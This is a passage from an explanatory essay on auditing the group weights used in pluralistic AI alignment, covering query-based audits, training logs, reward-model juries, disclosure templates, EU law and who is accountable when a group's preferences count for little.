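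They then do the same for B and C. If the three results add up to 1, they are consistent with a weighted sum. If all three are zero, the system may be using the max-min rule or the product of satisfactions, since both rank Q above P whenever Q gives every group something. To tell these two rules apart, they can test the system on a choice between an option that gives the groups 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and one that gives them 0.5 each. The product ranks the unequal option higher, by 0.144 to 0.125, while max-min ranks the equal one higher.

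This works well for a fixed formula and less well for a language model. In Du's tests, the least consistent model changed a fifth of its recommendations when it received the same prompt again. At that rate, each answer differs from the model's usual one about 11% of the time. A search of seven queries then has a 57% chance of getting at least one stray answer, and an early one sends the search into the wrong half of the range. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would reduce the risk to about 8%. That estimate is optimistic, because the search ends up comparing nearly tied options, where a model's answers probably vary most.

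Repeating a question doesn't show whether the answer depends on how the auditor asked it. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes how researchers translated 18 dilemmas into English and put them to eight language models again. Between two and six of each model's choices flipped. Comparisons between models were more reliable, and two Claude models, Opus and Haiku, stayed in the same order in both languages.

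*Utility Engineering* (2025) found more stability in an older model, GPT-4o. The model's preference rankings agreed strongly across seven languages, and when the researchers changed the punctuation or added typing errors. Rankings can agree strongly even if a few individual choices flip, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An auditor can be more confident about a model's general leanings than about how it would decide a particular close case.

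*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses techniques that would help auditors. It sets the models to choose the most likely next word every time, which removes nearly all the variation between runs, and it spreads its questions over five wordings. In some tests it also lets the models answer that two values matter equally or that the choice depends on the situation. Without such answers, an auditor may measure a weight that the model applies only because the auditor forced a choice. The drawback of removing randomness is that ordinary users may get answers from a version of the model that still has it.

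### When the weights change during training

Queries test the finished model, but a learned weight may have changed thousands of times during training. Srewa and colleagues ended some of APPA's training runs with a plain average, so an auditor who saw only that stage could wrongly conclude that every group had counted equally throughout.

White-box access to the finished model would not be enough to identify the weights either, because different weights can produce the same model. In simplified form, each training step changes the model's internal numbers by a weighted sum of the changes that each group's feedback would make on its own. Suppose that on one batch of questions, group A's feedback would raise a number by 2 and group B's would lower it by 1. With equal weights, the number rises by 0.5. On a different batch, where A's feedback would raise it by 1.5 and B's would lower it by 1,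 weights of 60% for A and 40% for B also raise it by 0.5.

Different training data can produce nearly identical models, even when the models have millions or billions of parameters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which examines whether a company can prove that it has removed someone's data from a model. They found that they could replace batches of training data with other batches that produced almost identical updates, so nobody could tell from the finished model which data the company had used. They conclude that outsiders can audit only the procedure. The same reasoning applies to aggregation weights, since an auditor who can't tell which data went into a model can hardly tell how much each group's data counted.

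To find out how the weights changed, an auditor needs a training log. Thudi and colleagues describe one called a proof of learning, which contains saved versions of the model along with the data and settings for each step. The auditor starts from one saved version, repeats the next step and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently. For APPA, the log would also need each group's rewards and history, and the fairness index. The auditor could then recompute every weight, see how long a country's weight was near zero, and find the step at which APPA switched to the plain average.

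However, a dishonest developer could use the same substitution of batches to write a log of training that never took place, and this log could pass the check. Passing therefore shows only that the weights in the log could have produced the model. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation as a remedy, in which a developer supplies a proof that a program ran as described.

Outsiders rarely see such records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers who grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, but judged in January 2026 that the top two were not yet feasible. Only the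 highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal would give auditors access to training processes, but because it is about safety and security, they wouldn't necessarily check whose preferences counted.

### A jury of reward models

A developer could avoid some of these problems by taking the aggregation out of training. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model drafts several answers and a jury of reward models, each imitating one person, ranks them all. An explicit voting rule then picks the answer that the user receives.

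The system builds each juror from a small set of basic reward functions, which it first learns from many people's comparisons. A few numbers measure how much each person cares about each function, so a new juror has to answer only a few questions. As public values change, the operator can add jurors without retraining the language model. Each juror has one vote, so a group's nominal weight is its share of the seats.

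Freedman argues that this makes aggregation auditable, because an outsider can see how each juror ranked the answers and trace how the rule turned those rankings into a result. This is true of the vote itself. If the agency's jury has six seats for A, three for B and one for C, X wins with six votes under plurality, which counts only first choices. Under the Borda count, Y wins, as it did when the agency fitted a single reward model. Anyone who has the ten ballots can check both results and see what would happen if B had one more seat, whereas a single reward model provides no ballots to check.

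Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who differed in how strongly they held six values, including care, loyalty and purity. The jurors voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions.

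On gender equality, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the 16th-century jury's preferred answer, while the Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head victories, most often chose the 20th-century jury's. The random selection of jurors also affected the result. Freedman drew 200 mixed juries of 30, and under every rule the most frequent winner on this question lost in at least a third of them. Freedman does not draw general conclusions from so few questions, but the results give an auditor good reason to ask how the operator chose the jurors and the rule.

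The jurors themselves are harder to audit. In the simulation, the reward models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the people they imitated. Conditions were favourable, because Freedman specified the basic reward functions in advance instead of learning them from data. To check models of real people, an auditor would have to ask those people whether their models had voted as they would have. Freedman also acknowledges that basic functions learned from data are not inherently interpretable, so an auditor might see that a juror ranked Z first without being able to tell why.

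Freedman warns that without enough transparency or public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". The ballots don't show whether the jurors resemble the people the decision affects, or which answers the language model failed to propose. If the model never proposed Z, X would win under the Borda count too, and an auditor who recounted the ballots would find nothing wrong.

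## What must be written down about the weights?

An auditor can replay a training run or recount a jury's ballots only if somebody kept the records. Developers already have several templates for describing AI systems, and some developers are legally required to describe theirs, but the people who wrote the templates and laws mostly weren't thinking about aggregation weights.

### Datasheets, model cards and Reward Reports

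Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards in 2019. The creators of a dataset use a datasheet to describe why and how they collected it, who took part and which subpopulations it covers. If the agency with three groups published one for its comparisons, readers would learn that group A supplied 60% of them and could guess at the implicit weights. Developers use a model card to describe what a model is for and how well it performs, if possible for each group separately. Readers of the agency's model card might learn that group C gets worse answers than group A. Neither document has a place to record how the training procedure combined the groups' preferences.

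*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides a machine learning task into the data, the model and the optimization problem, and proposes a third document to cover the last. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) set out a six-section template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They hold that for many systems the choice of what to optimize "amounts to a political decision", so developers have to give their reasons as well as their mathematics. The template's most relevant question is about the reward function, which is the objective in reinforcement learning. Developers who scaled several terms and combined them into one must explain how they chose the scaling. When the terms are different groups' rewards, the scaling factors are aggregation weights.

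Other questions would reveal choices that affect the weights indirectly. Developers report whether they reweighted, filtered or discarded any data, so an agency that kept only the majority's choice on each pair would have to disclose this. They list the measures they monitor but left out of the objective, such as differences between demographic groups, and explain why. They also describe what would make them revisit the report, such as a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, Gilbert and colleagues asked who had a say in the specification and who could veto the chatbot's public operation.

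Reward Reports are meant to be living documents, with a changelog that explains each update to a deployed system. APPA's weights change much more often, at every step of a single training run. Its developers could honestly answer every question in the template by giving the softmax formula and the temperature, but readers still wouldn't know whether any group had ever held two thirds of the weight.

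Developers may also combine preferences before any weights are applied. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the governance of public space, describes training an image generator on people's comparisons of pictures. People judged each pair on several criteria that the community had defined, and they could answer that they were neutral. The training method accepts only one winner per pair, so the project had to document how it reduced these answers to a single label. After training, it counted how often people were still neutral, and treated those answers as a possible reason for more deliberation instead of as noise. Few of the templates' questions are this specific, but an outsider needs this kind of detail to work out whose preferences the labels reflect.

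### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding of a decline and adds that nobody has the standardized data needed to track fairness over time.

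Several of the 100 indicators cover topics related to the weights. One covers the learning objective at each stage of training, and others cover the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who produced it, where those people live and how the company pays them. None covers how the company combined the preferences of people who disagreed. A company could therefore score 100 without telling readers whether German raters' preferences counted twice as much as Spanish raters'.

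An extra indicator might help, because companies respond to the index. In 2024, when its team first required them to submit their own reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the effect is limited. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), only seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the latest edition, and the index's team had to compile the other six. The models in that edition, including Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, also now have successors.

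A company's own system card is usually the most detailed public document about a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages, most of them about tests of the models. Little more than a page of the introduction describes the training data, the training process and the crowd workers. After the first stage of training, Anthropic trained the models to act on the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It also engaged workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage leaves out how many workers there were, where they came from and how the company combined their choices when they disagreed.

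How much this matters depends on how the workers chose between answers. If they judged which answer fitted the constitution better, they were extending the company's judgment, and the people who wrote the constitution had most of the influence. If they picked whichever answer they liked, the mix of workers mattered a lot. Readers can't tell from the introduction which they did. Anthropic isn't unusual in this, and its earlier release in June was no more open. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

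### What European law requires

Three European Union laws require some companies to explain what their systems optimize or how they rank things. The AI Act fits aggregation weights best. Its Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that decides who gets a public benefit, to document "what the system is designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters". Annex XI has almost the same wording for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Both annexes also require documentation of the key design choices and the reasons for them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a form that lists the Annex XI requirements as fields to fill in.

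In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the numbers inside a model, so regulators would first have to accept that the word covers aggregation weights. Even if they didn't, a company that uses the max-min rule could hardly describe what its model is designed to optimize without mentioning the rule. A company with a single reward model could more easily write only that its model optimizes for "human preferences".

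Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems, such as those that rank posts in a feed, in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation gives marketplaces a similar duty to the businesses that sell through them. Neither article requires platforms to publish actual numbers, as X did.

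| Rule | Who receives the information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV (high-risk systems) | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Annex XI (general-purpose models) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Applies since August 2025; models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions | Applies since February 2024 |
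| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Business users; for search engines, the public | Applied from July 2020; the European Commission proposed repeal in November 2025 |

The postponement comes from an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Businesses that plan to rely on the Platform-to-Business Regulation should check that it still applies.

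None of these provisions was written for a weight that changes at every training step. They seem to cover the method that produces such a weight, but not its successive values. A provider that used APPA would probably have to describe the softmax formula and explain its choice of temperature, since these are key design choices. The two annexes do not seem to require a log of each group's weight. Similarly, YouTube reselects some ranking weights every day, and a sentence in its terms about the goals behind them could stay true while all the numbers changed. Regulators and courts may read the wording more strictly.

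The AI Act also gives members of a group no right to see the documentation, though an official who requests it could find out why the group's weight is low.

### A sample record

The necessary information would fit on one page. The example record below describes an imaginary agency that trained an assistant for residents with a method like APPA's. Its figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

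| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | A (60% of residents), B (30%) and C (10%), by preferred language |
| Who defined them | The agency's research office, from registration forms. People who left the question blank count in A |
| Source of preferences | A survey of 400 people per group. A statistical model fills in missing answers |
| Scale | 0 to 1, for how closely an answer matches the group's survey responses |
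| Objective | APPA's combined reward, or a plain average when the fairness index is 0.99 or more. The format score enters after the index |
| Settings | Temperature 0.1, smoothing 0.8, threshold 0.99, all copied from published research |
| Earlier stages | Training on the most common answer across all groups |
| Weights over 200 steps | A 10–33%, B 26–33%, C 33–64%. C's peak came at step 19. Equal weights from step 30 |
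| Alternatives | Threshold 0.90: equal weights throughout. Temperature 0.5: a peak of 40% for C. Plain average: C finished at 0.76 |
| Results, start to finish | A 0.80 to 0.84, B 0.70 to 0.82, C 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Decision-maker | Ana Moreno, director of services, 2 March 2026. Reason: the old service answered C's questions worst |

The weights follow from APPA's formulas, assuming each group's reward rises steadily from its starting figure to its final one. A record needs to include the range of each weight because the final and average values can hide aחgh peak. C's weight reached 64%, but it ended at 33% and averaged 37% over the whole run. The record also shows that the adaptive weights were active for only 29 of the 200 steps. Anyone who had heard that the assistant gives priority to the worst-served group could reasonably ask the director about the other 171 steps.

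Whether the fairness index is calculated before or after adding the format score can decide whether the weights matter at all. In APPA, 85% of each group's reward depends on how well an answer matches the group's views, and 15% on whether the answer has the right format. Suppose three groups have rewards for matching of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every answer has a perfect format. Adding the format score changes the rewards to 0.83, 0.745 and 0.66. The gaps shrink, and the fairness index rises from 0.987 to 0.991. That is above the threshold, so the group furthest behind gets a third of the weight instead of two thirds. Judging by their formulas, Srewa and colleagues seem to calculate the index before adding the format score, but they don't state the order.

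Their paper is otherwise fairly well documented. It reports that the models' first stage of training used only the most common answer across all groups, which the researchers acknowledge works against minorities. Someone who examined only the adaptive weights would miss this earlier decision.

The results for individual groups are harder to interpret. A chart for Gemma-2-2B gives eight countries scores of 0.88 or 0.89, but the table lists an average of 0.861 over all countries and a lowest score of 0.843. Either the worst-off country isn't among the eight, or the chart and the table come from different evaluations. A record meant to show how the worst-off group fared should name that group.

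### What the October 2026 review would add

In their review, Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting results on pluralistic alignment. Researchers should state how the system should handle disagreement, which population defines success, and how they sampled it. They should also describe how they collected people's judgments and the candidate answers, how they obtained the model's responses, and which metric tests their claim. Any conclusion about a subgroup should include the subgroup's sample size and a measure of uncertainty.

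By this standard the sample record has gaps. It lacks a margin of error for C's rise from 0.60 to 0.80, and it omits who wrote the answer options in the survey. The minimum standard itself doesn't cover aggregation weights, but Wu and Bodhwani recommend elsewhere stating whether a system estimates what a population thinks or deliberately changes the balance. The agency deliberately changed the balance when it let a tenth of the residents have 64% of the weight. That may be a good policy, but nobody should then quote the assistant's answers as the typical resident's opinion.

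Results for each group are essential because an overall match can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally sized groups, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that half of the whole population prefers A.

Their most useful addition is about constraints, the limits on what a system may say regardless of anyone's preferences. They want researchers to report what is off limits, who decided this, and whether the rule suppresses some populations more than others. Suppose the agency's assistant refuses to recommend home remedies, and that 1% of A, 1% of B and 15% of C would like it to. The rule frustrates only 2.4% of all residents, but nearly two thirds of them belong to C. This wouldn't show up in the weights, which apply only to the answers that the rule allows, so C would never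 get such an answer even if it had all the weight.

The agency may be right to refuse, since some home remedies are dangerous. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a pluralistic system need not support every preference. They suggest that in high-stakes settings both the aggregation rule and the safety limits may need to be justified through public participation or by an institution with authority. The sample record should therefore have one more line, giving the rule, the person who approved it and the share of each group it affects.

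### Objections to disclosure

Companies can object that their weights are trade secrets. Finding good weights takes a lot of work, as Facebook did when it ran 40 live tests in a single search for them, and a competitor could copy the result without repeating that work. This objection is fair for platforms, though weights that suit one company's prediction model may be of little use with another's. It is weaker for group weights in a language model, because those depend on the groups and surveys that the developer chose. In either case, a company can protect its secrets by restricting who reads the record, so secrecy doesn't justify keeping no record. Under the AI Act, for example, the documentation goes to authorities, and the Platform-to-Business Regulation states that companies need not disclose their algorithms.

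Gaming is a more serious problem. A marketing agency has already turned X's published weights into a guide to reaching more people. With learned weights, a group could gain by pretending to be dissatisfied. In the example with rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best-served group has 9% of the weight. If it consistently reported 0.5 instead of 0.8, its weight would rise to 67%.

A group doesn't need the exact numbers to gain weight by underreporting its satisfaction. It only has to know that the system favours whoever is behind, which any honest description of the method would reveal. Keeping the temperature secret would make the gain harder to predict without removing the incentive. A better defence is to measure satisfaction in a way the group can't easily manipulate, such as a survey of randomly chosen members. An operator can also publish the weights after training ends, when false reports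 can no longer change them. A feed that keeps running has no such end point, so platforms have a stronger case for delaying publication or showing the numbers only to auditors.

Finally, published numbers can mislead, as X's weight on copied links misled many people. In the sample record, readers could similarly mistake C's peak weight of 64% for its share of influence, which was about 70% at that step because the weight appears twice in APPA's formula. The best remedy is to publish each group's results and share of influence alongside the weights, so that readers can notice when they have misread a weight. Without any figures, they would have to rely on the agency's description of whom it favours, which can be just as misleading and is harder to check.

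## Who is accountable for the result, and how can a group challenge it?

A complete record would let group C see how much its preferences had counted, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to defend the numbers. Most later writers on algorithms use the account of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These have to be possible, even if they don't follow, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, for example, but a parliament that reads their reports can put pressure on a minister.

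By this definition, consulting the groups beforehand doesn't make an agency accountable. Bovens treats consultation as input into a decision, whereas accountability mostly comes after the decision.

Suppose the imaginary agency from the sample record deploys its assistant, and group C complains and asks who is accountable for how it fared in training. C ended training with the lowest score of the three groups, 0.80, and the adaptive weights favoured it for only 29 of the 200 steps.

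### Who would have to answer

The researchers who devised the method understand the weights best, and the agency copied its settings from their work. But they have never dealt with C and owe it no explanation. They answer to their own profession, where reviewers can reject a paper and colleagues can criticize it.

The agency's engineers are closer. They decided to copy the settings, and they answer to their managers for that decision. But making them answer to C would be a mistake if they had no say in the objective. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A junior engineer who entered 0.99 because a paper recommended it would fit this description.

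The agency is the best candidate to hold accountable. It chose the method, it can retrain the model, and its director can lose her job. According to Bovens, when many people have contributed to a decision, a forum can hold to account the whole organization, its head, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to what they did. The last option is the fairest way to assign blame, but it takes a long time to work out who did what. C mainly wants the weights changed, so it can start with the organization and leave the division of blame for later.

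C's representatives may have helped write the survey, and the agency might reply that these representatives agreed to everything. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) warns that participatory design makes it possible to shift blame onto the people a system harms. The representatives owe C's members an account of the positions they took, but that doesn't relieve the agency of its own duty. A regulator is normally a forum, but it becomes an actor if it ignores C's complaint and a parliament asks why.

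### Could the answer be nobody?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may be no one who can fairly take responsibility. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so no manual can transfer control in this way.

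Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings while in use. The manufacturer also can't promise to eliminate errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas can't bridge.

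Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides responses to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) is in the first group. It holds designers responsible for a medical system's design and performance, and doctors for acting on its output. It compares a truly unforeseeable result to a patient's unexpected allergic reaction to a drug, which nobody thinks reveals a gap in our moral concepts. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* even welcomes some gaps, because when every option wrongs somebody, it may be a relief that no official has to bear the blame. But C could hardly accept such a gap over its own weight, because C would then have nobody to persuade.

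The lift example also differs from an aggregation weight because it concerns one bad half hour, while a weight has a lasting effect. If people on the 34th floor waited longer than everyone else all year, the building's manager could find that in the logs and change the settings. An agency that keeps a log can see the effect of a weight in the same way.

Nor is a learned weight as unpredictable as the argument requires. In APPA every group's history lies between 0 and 1, so the formula puts a ceiling on how much weight any group can get. The ceiling applies when one group has a history of 0 and all the others have 1:

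highest possible weight = 1 / (1 + (number of groups − 1) × exp(−1 / temperature))

With three groups, the most weight one group can receive is 99.99% at a temperature of 0.1, 79% at 0.5, and 50% at 1.44. Anyone who sets the temperature at 0.1 therefore allows one group to take nearly all the weight, and can easily calculate this before training starts. They chose the range that C's weight could fall in, even though they couldn't predict its value at step 19.

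### Many hands

More often there are too many people to blame. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) names this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others are treating errors as inevitable bugs, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. An official who says "the algorithm set the weight" is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet caused the injury but intended nothing.

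Cooper and colleagues apply the problem to machine learning, where harm can come from the choice of data, the definition of the task, a hyperparameter or even a random seed. Many developers also build on a model that another company trained for general use. In the agency's case, each of four parties could have lowered C's score: the company that trained the base model, the company that ran the survey, the statistician who filled in the missing answers, and the engineer who trained the first stage on the most common answer across all groups.

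*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a person as responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy that would have prevented it, and says there is a gap if no one did. Suppose one engineer sets the fairness threshold at 0.9 and another sets the temperature at 5. With rewards and histories of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the lagging group then has a third of the influence, compared with 72% at the published settings. Neither engineer could have prevented this alone, so there is a responsibility gap. If the first had chosen 0.99, the high temperature would still have made the weights nearly equal, and if the second had chosen 0.1, the low threshold would still have switched the weights off.

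An auditor who changes one setting at a time would wrongly clear them both, so audits have to test combinations of settings too. The gap closes if one person has authority over both settings, as the agency's director does. This is a practical reason for one person to approve the whole objective, even if several specialists prepare its parts.

### Weights that a trial run would have shown

Perhaps whoever picks the objective should be accountable for any weights that a trial run would have revealed. They could not then use the excuse that the optimizer chose the weights. They would also gain nothing by skipping the trial to stay ignorant, because they would be as accountable as a team that ran it and ignored the result.

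*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) supports the claim with a similar principle for liability. People can be liable for an output they did not intend if their decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. Designers who build randomness into a system are responsible for the distribution they chose, including what they should have known about its extremes. For APPA, the category would be one group taking most of the weight for part of the training, which follows directly from a low temperature.

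Ordinary people seem to agree. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged a developer about equally whether it had ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit or had never run them. Participants also still saw developers as a cause of harm when an AI had played the leading part. These findings suggest that "we never checked" would be a poor defence before a public forum, though popular opinion doesn't settle what is fair.

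This claim has limits. A trial on a small model can mislead. An agency that compared APPA with the min rule on the US surveys using only the smallest model would have been misled. Pinterest's estimates for its least active users also pointed in the wrong direction before the live test. And when a system reselects its weights every day, as YouTube's does, no trial can cover next year's data.

So it is reasonable to hold the person who picks the objective responsible for what a competent trial would have shown, and to expect them to keep monitoring the weights if they keep changing. Being accountable for a weight is also different from being at fault. A director who ran a sensible trial and was surprised later still owes C an explanation and perhaps a correction, but she doesn't deserve the same treatment as a director who never checked.

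### Is designing the system a form of policymaking?

A public body may owe people more than an explanation afterwards. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies make policy when they adopt machine learning systems, often without noticing. A system's design settles questions about goals, values and acceptable risk that officials used to decide, and it keeps settling them as the system adapts. But agencies usually buy these systems through ordinary purchasing procedures, so the supplier makes the design choices, the public has no say, and no one records reasons that a court could review.

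Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices more like regulations, with expert input, public participation and stated reasons. They also want designs that keep the policy choices visible, so staff and outsiders can contest them while the system is in use. If the agency followed this advice, it would publish its proposed groups, scale and temperature, invite comments, and respond to them before training the assistant.

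There is a serious case for leaving the choice to experts. Few residents have a view on a technical setting such as the temperature of a softmax, and a consultation on it would mostly attract organized interests. Public processes are slow, and some weights change daily. Elected legislatures routinely delegate technical questions, and that delegation is itself democratic. Affected people may even prefer the experts. In the lung dispute, patient groups objected when the board overrode its specialist committee.

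These points justify delegating calculations, but not settings that contain a judgment about whom to favour. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, note that developers choosing hyperparameters can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. One way to check such a claim is to change the setting and see who gains or loses. In the sample record, a higher temperature would have sharply reduced C's peak weight, so the agency should have to defend its temperature in public. If changing the batch size leaves every group's result about the same, engineers can choose the batch size themselves.

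When weights change constantly, the public can comment on the formula, the limits on any group's weight, and the results each group should get, but not on each value. An agency that then stays within those limits is applying a policy and would need a new round of comment only to change the limits.

### What one person can demand

If C's members live in the European Union, they have some individual rights against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law with its own safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles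 them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her finances too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, such as its weights, it can't simply refuse to give one. It has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then balances the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

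Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision.

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Significant decisions that a computer makes alone | Meaningful information about the logic, as the court explained it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
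| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, even if a person has the final say | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so claimants should check the current text. It is less clear when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The Act's general starting date is 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems did not name Article 86. But the amendment also appears to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply to Annex III systems in December 2027, an organization could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover any system.

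### Why individual rights miss the weights

These rights can expose a weight when a person's group is one of the inputs. Suppose the agency's software ranks applicants for a grant and adds points for members of A. A rejected applicant from C could learn that the same application from a member of A would have succeeded, and would then have good grounds to complain.

Most aggregation weights don't work like that. In the choice between X, Y and Z, suppose the area has 10,000 residents, 1,000 of them in C. If one member of C changes a rating from 0 to 1, C's average rises by 0.001 and the option's total score by 0.0001. X beats Y by 0.07, 700 times as much. The agency could truthfully tell every resident that different personal data would not have changed the result. C's members need to know what would have happened if C's *weight* had been different, and the court's ruling doesn't guarantee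 them that information.

Many of the harms are also too small individually for the law to cover. Suppose the assistant gives bad answers to 10% of other residents' questions and 12% of C's, because C had little weight in training. A member of C who asks 50 questions a year gets six bad answers on average instead of five. No one could tell the extra bad answer from bad luck, and it is unlikely to count as a significant effect. But if all thousand members of C ask that many questions, together they get about 1,000 extra bad answers a year.

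If 38 members pooled their records for a year, they would have about 1,900 answers. That would give them roughly a four in five chance of showing that the gap isn't luck, if the answers are independent and they know the 10% figure for everyone else. Cooper and colleagues describe a related difficulty. When a system makes more errors for a whole population but injures one member of it, it is hard to say whether the operator is accountable to the population or only to that person.

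Individual access rights can help a group pool its data. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and Ola to give some drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them, after drivers' organizations supported their requests. The responses to many such requests can be combined into a dataset about the group, although each request is legally about one person.

### Acting as a group

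European law also lets some organizations sue on other people's behalf. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a nonprofit can represent people who ask it to, and member states may let it act without being asked. A 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved bodies sue companies that harm consumers collectively by breaking certain laws, including the AI Act. But all these routes require a breach of some law, and giving a group a low weight isn't a breach in itself.

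Discrimination law may fill part of the gap where the group has a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity. In Italy, three trade unions challenged Deliveroo's system for deciding which riders could book shifts first. The system lowered the priority of riders who missed booked sessions for any reason, including to strike. At the end of 2020, a court in Bologna found this discriminatory and ordered the company to pay €50,000. The unions didn't have to identify an individual victim. But Deliveroo had already stopped using the system, so the ruling didn't change any weights.

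In the United States, class actions have had some success against whole formulas. Adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a tool that set their care budgets. In 2016 a federal judge found the tool so unreliable that it violated their right to due process, and in the settlement the state agreed to develop a new one.

The estimation of kidney function is the clearest case of a group getting a number changed. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Researchers had fitted that number to data, so it was learned in much the same sense as a learned weight. American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. An estimate that would have been 18 for anyone else was 20.9 for a Black patient, who therefore could not yet start accumulating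 time.

Students, doctors and patients campaigned for years to have the multiplier removed, and they succeeded. Two professional societies recommended an equation without it in 2021, and the transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list in 2022. From January 2023 the network also repaired some of the harm by requiring hospitals to look for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to credit them with the lost time.

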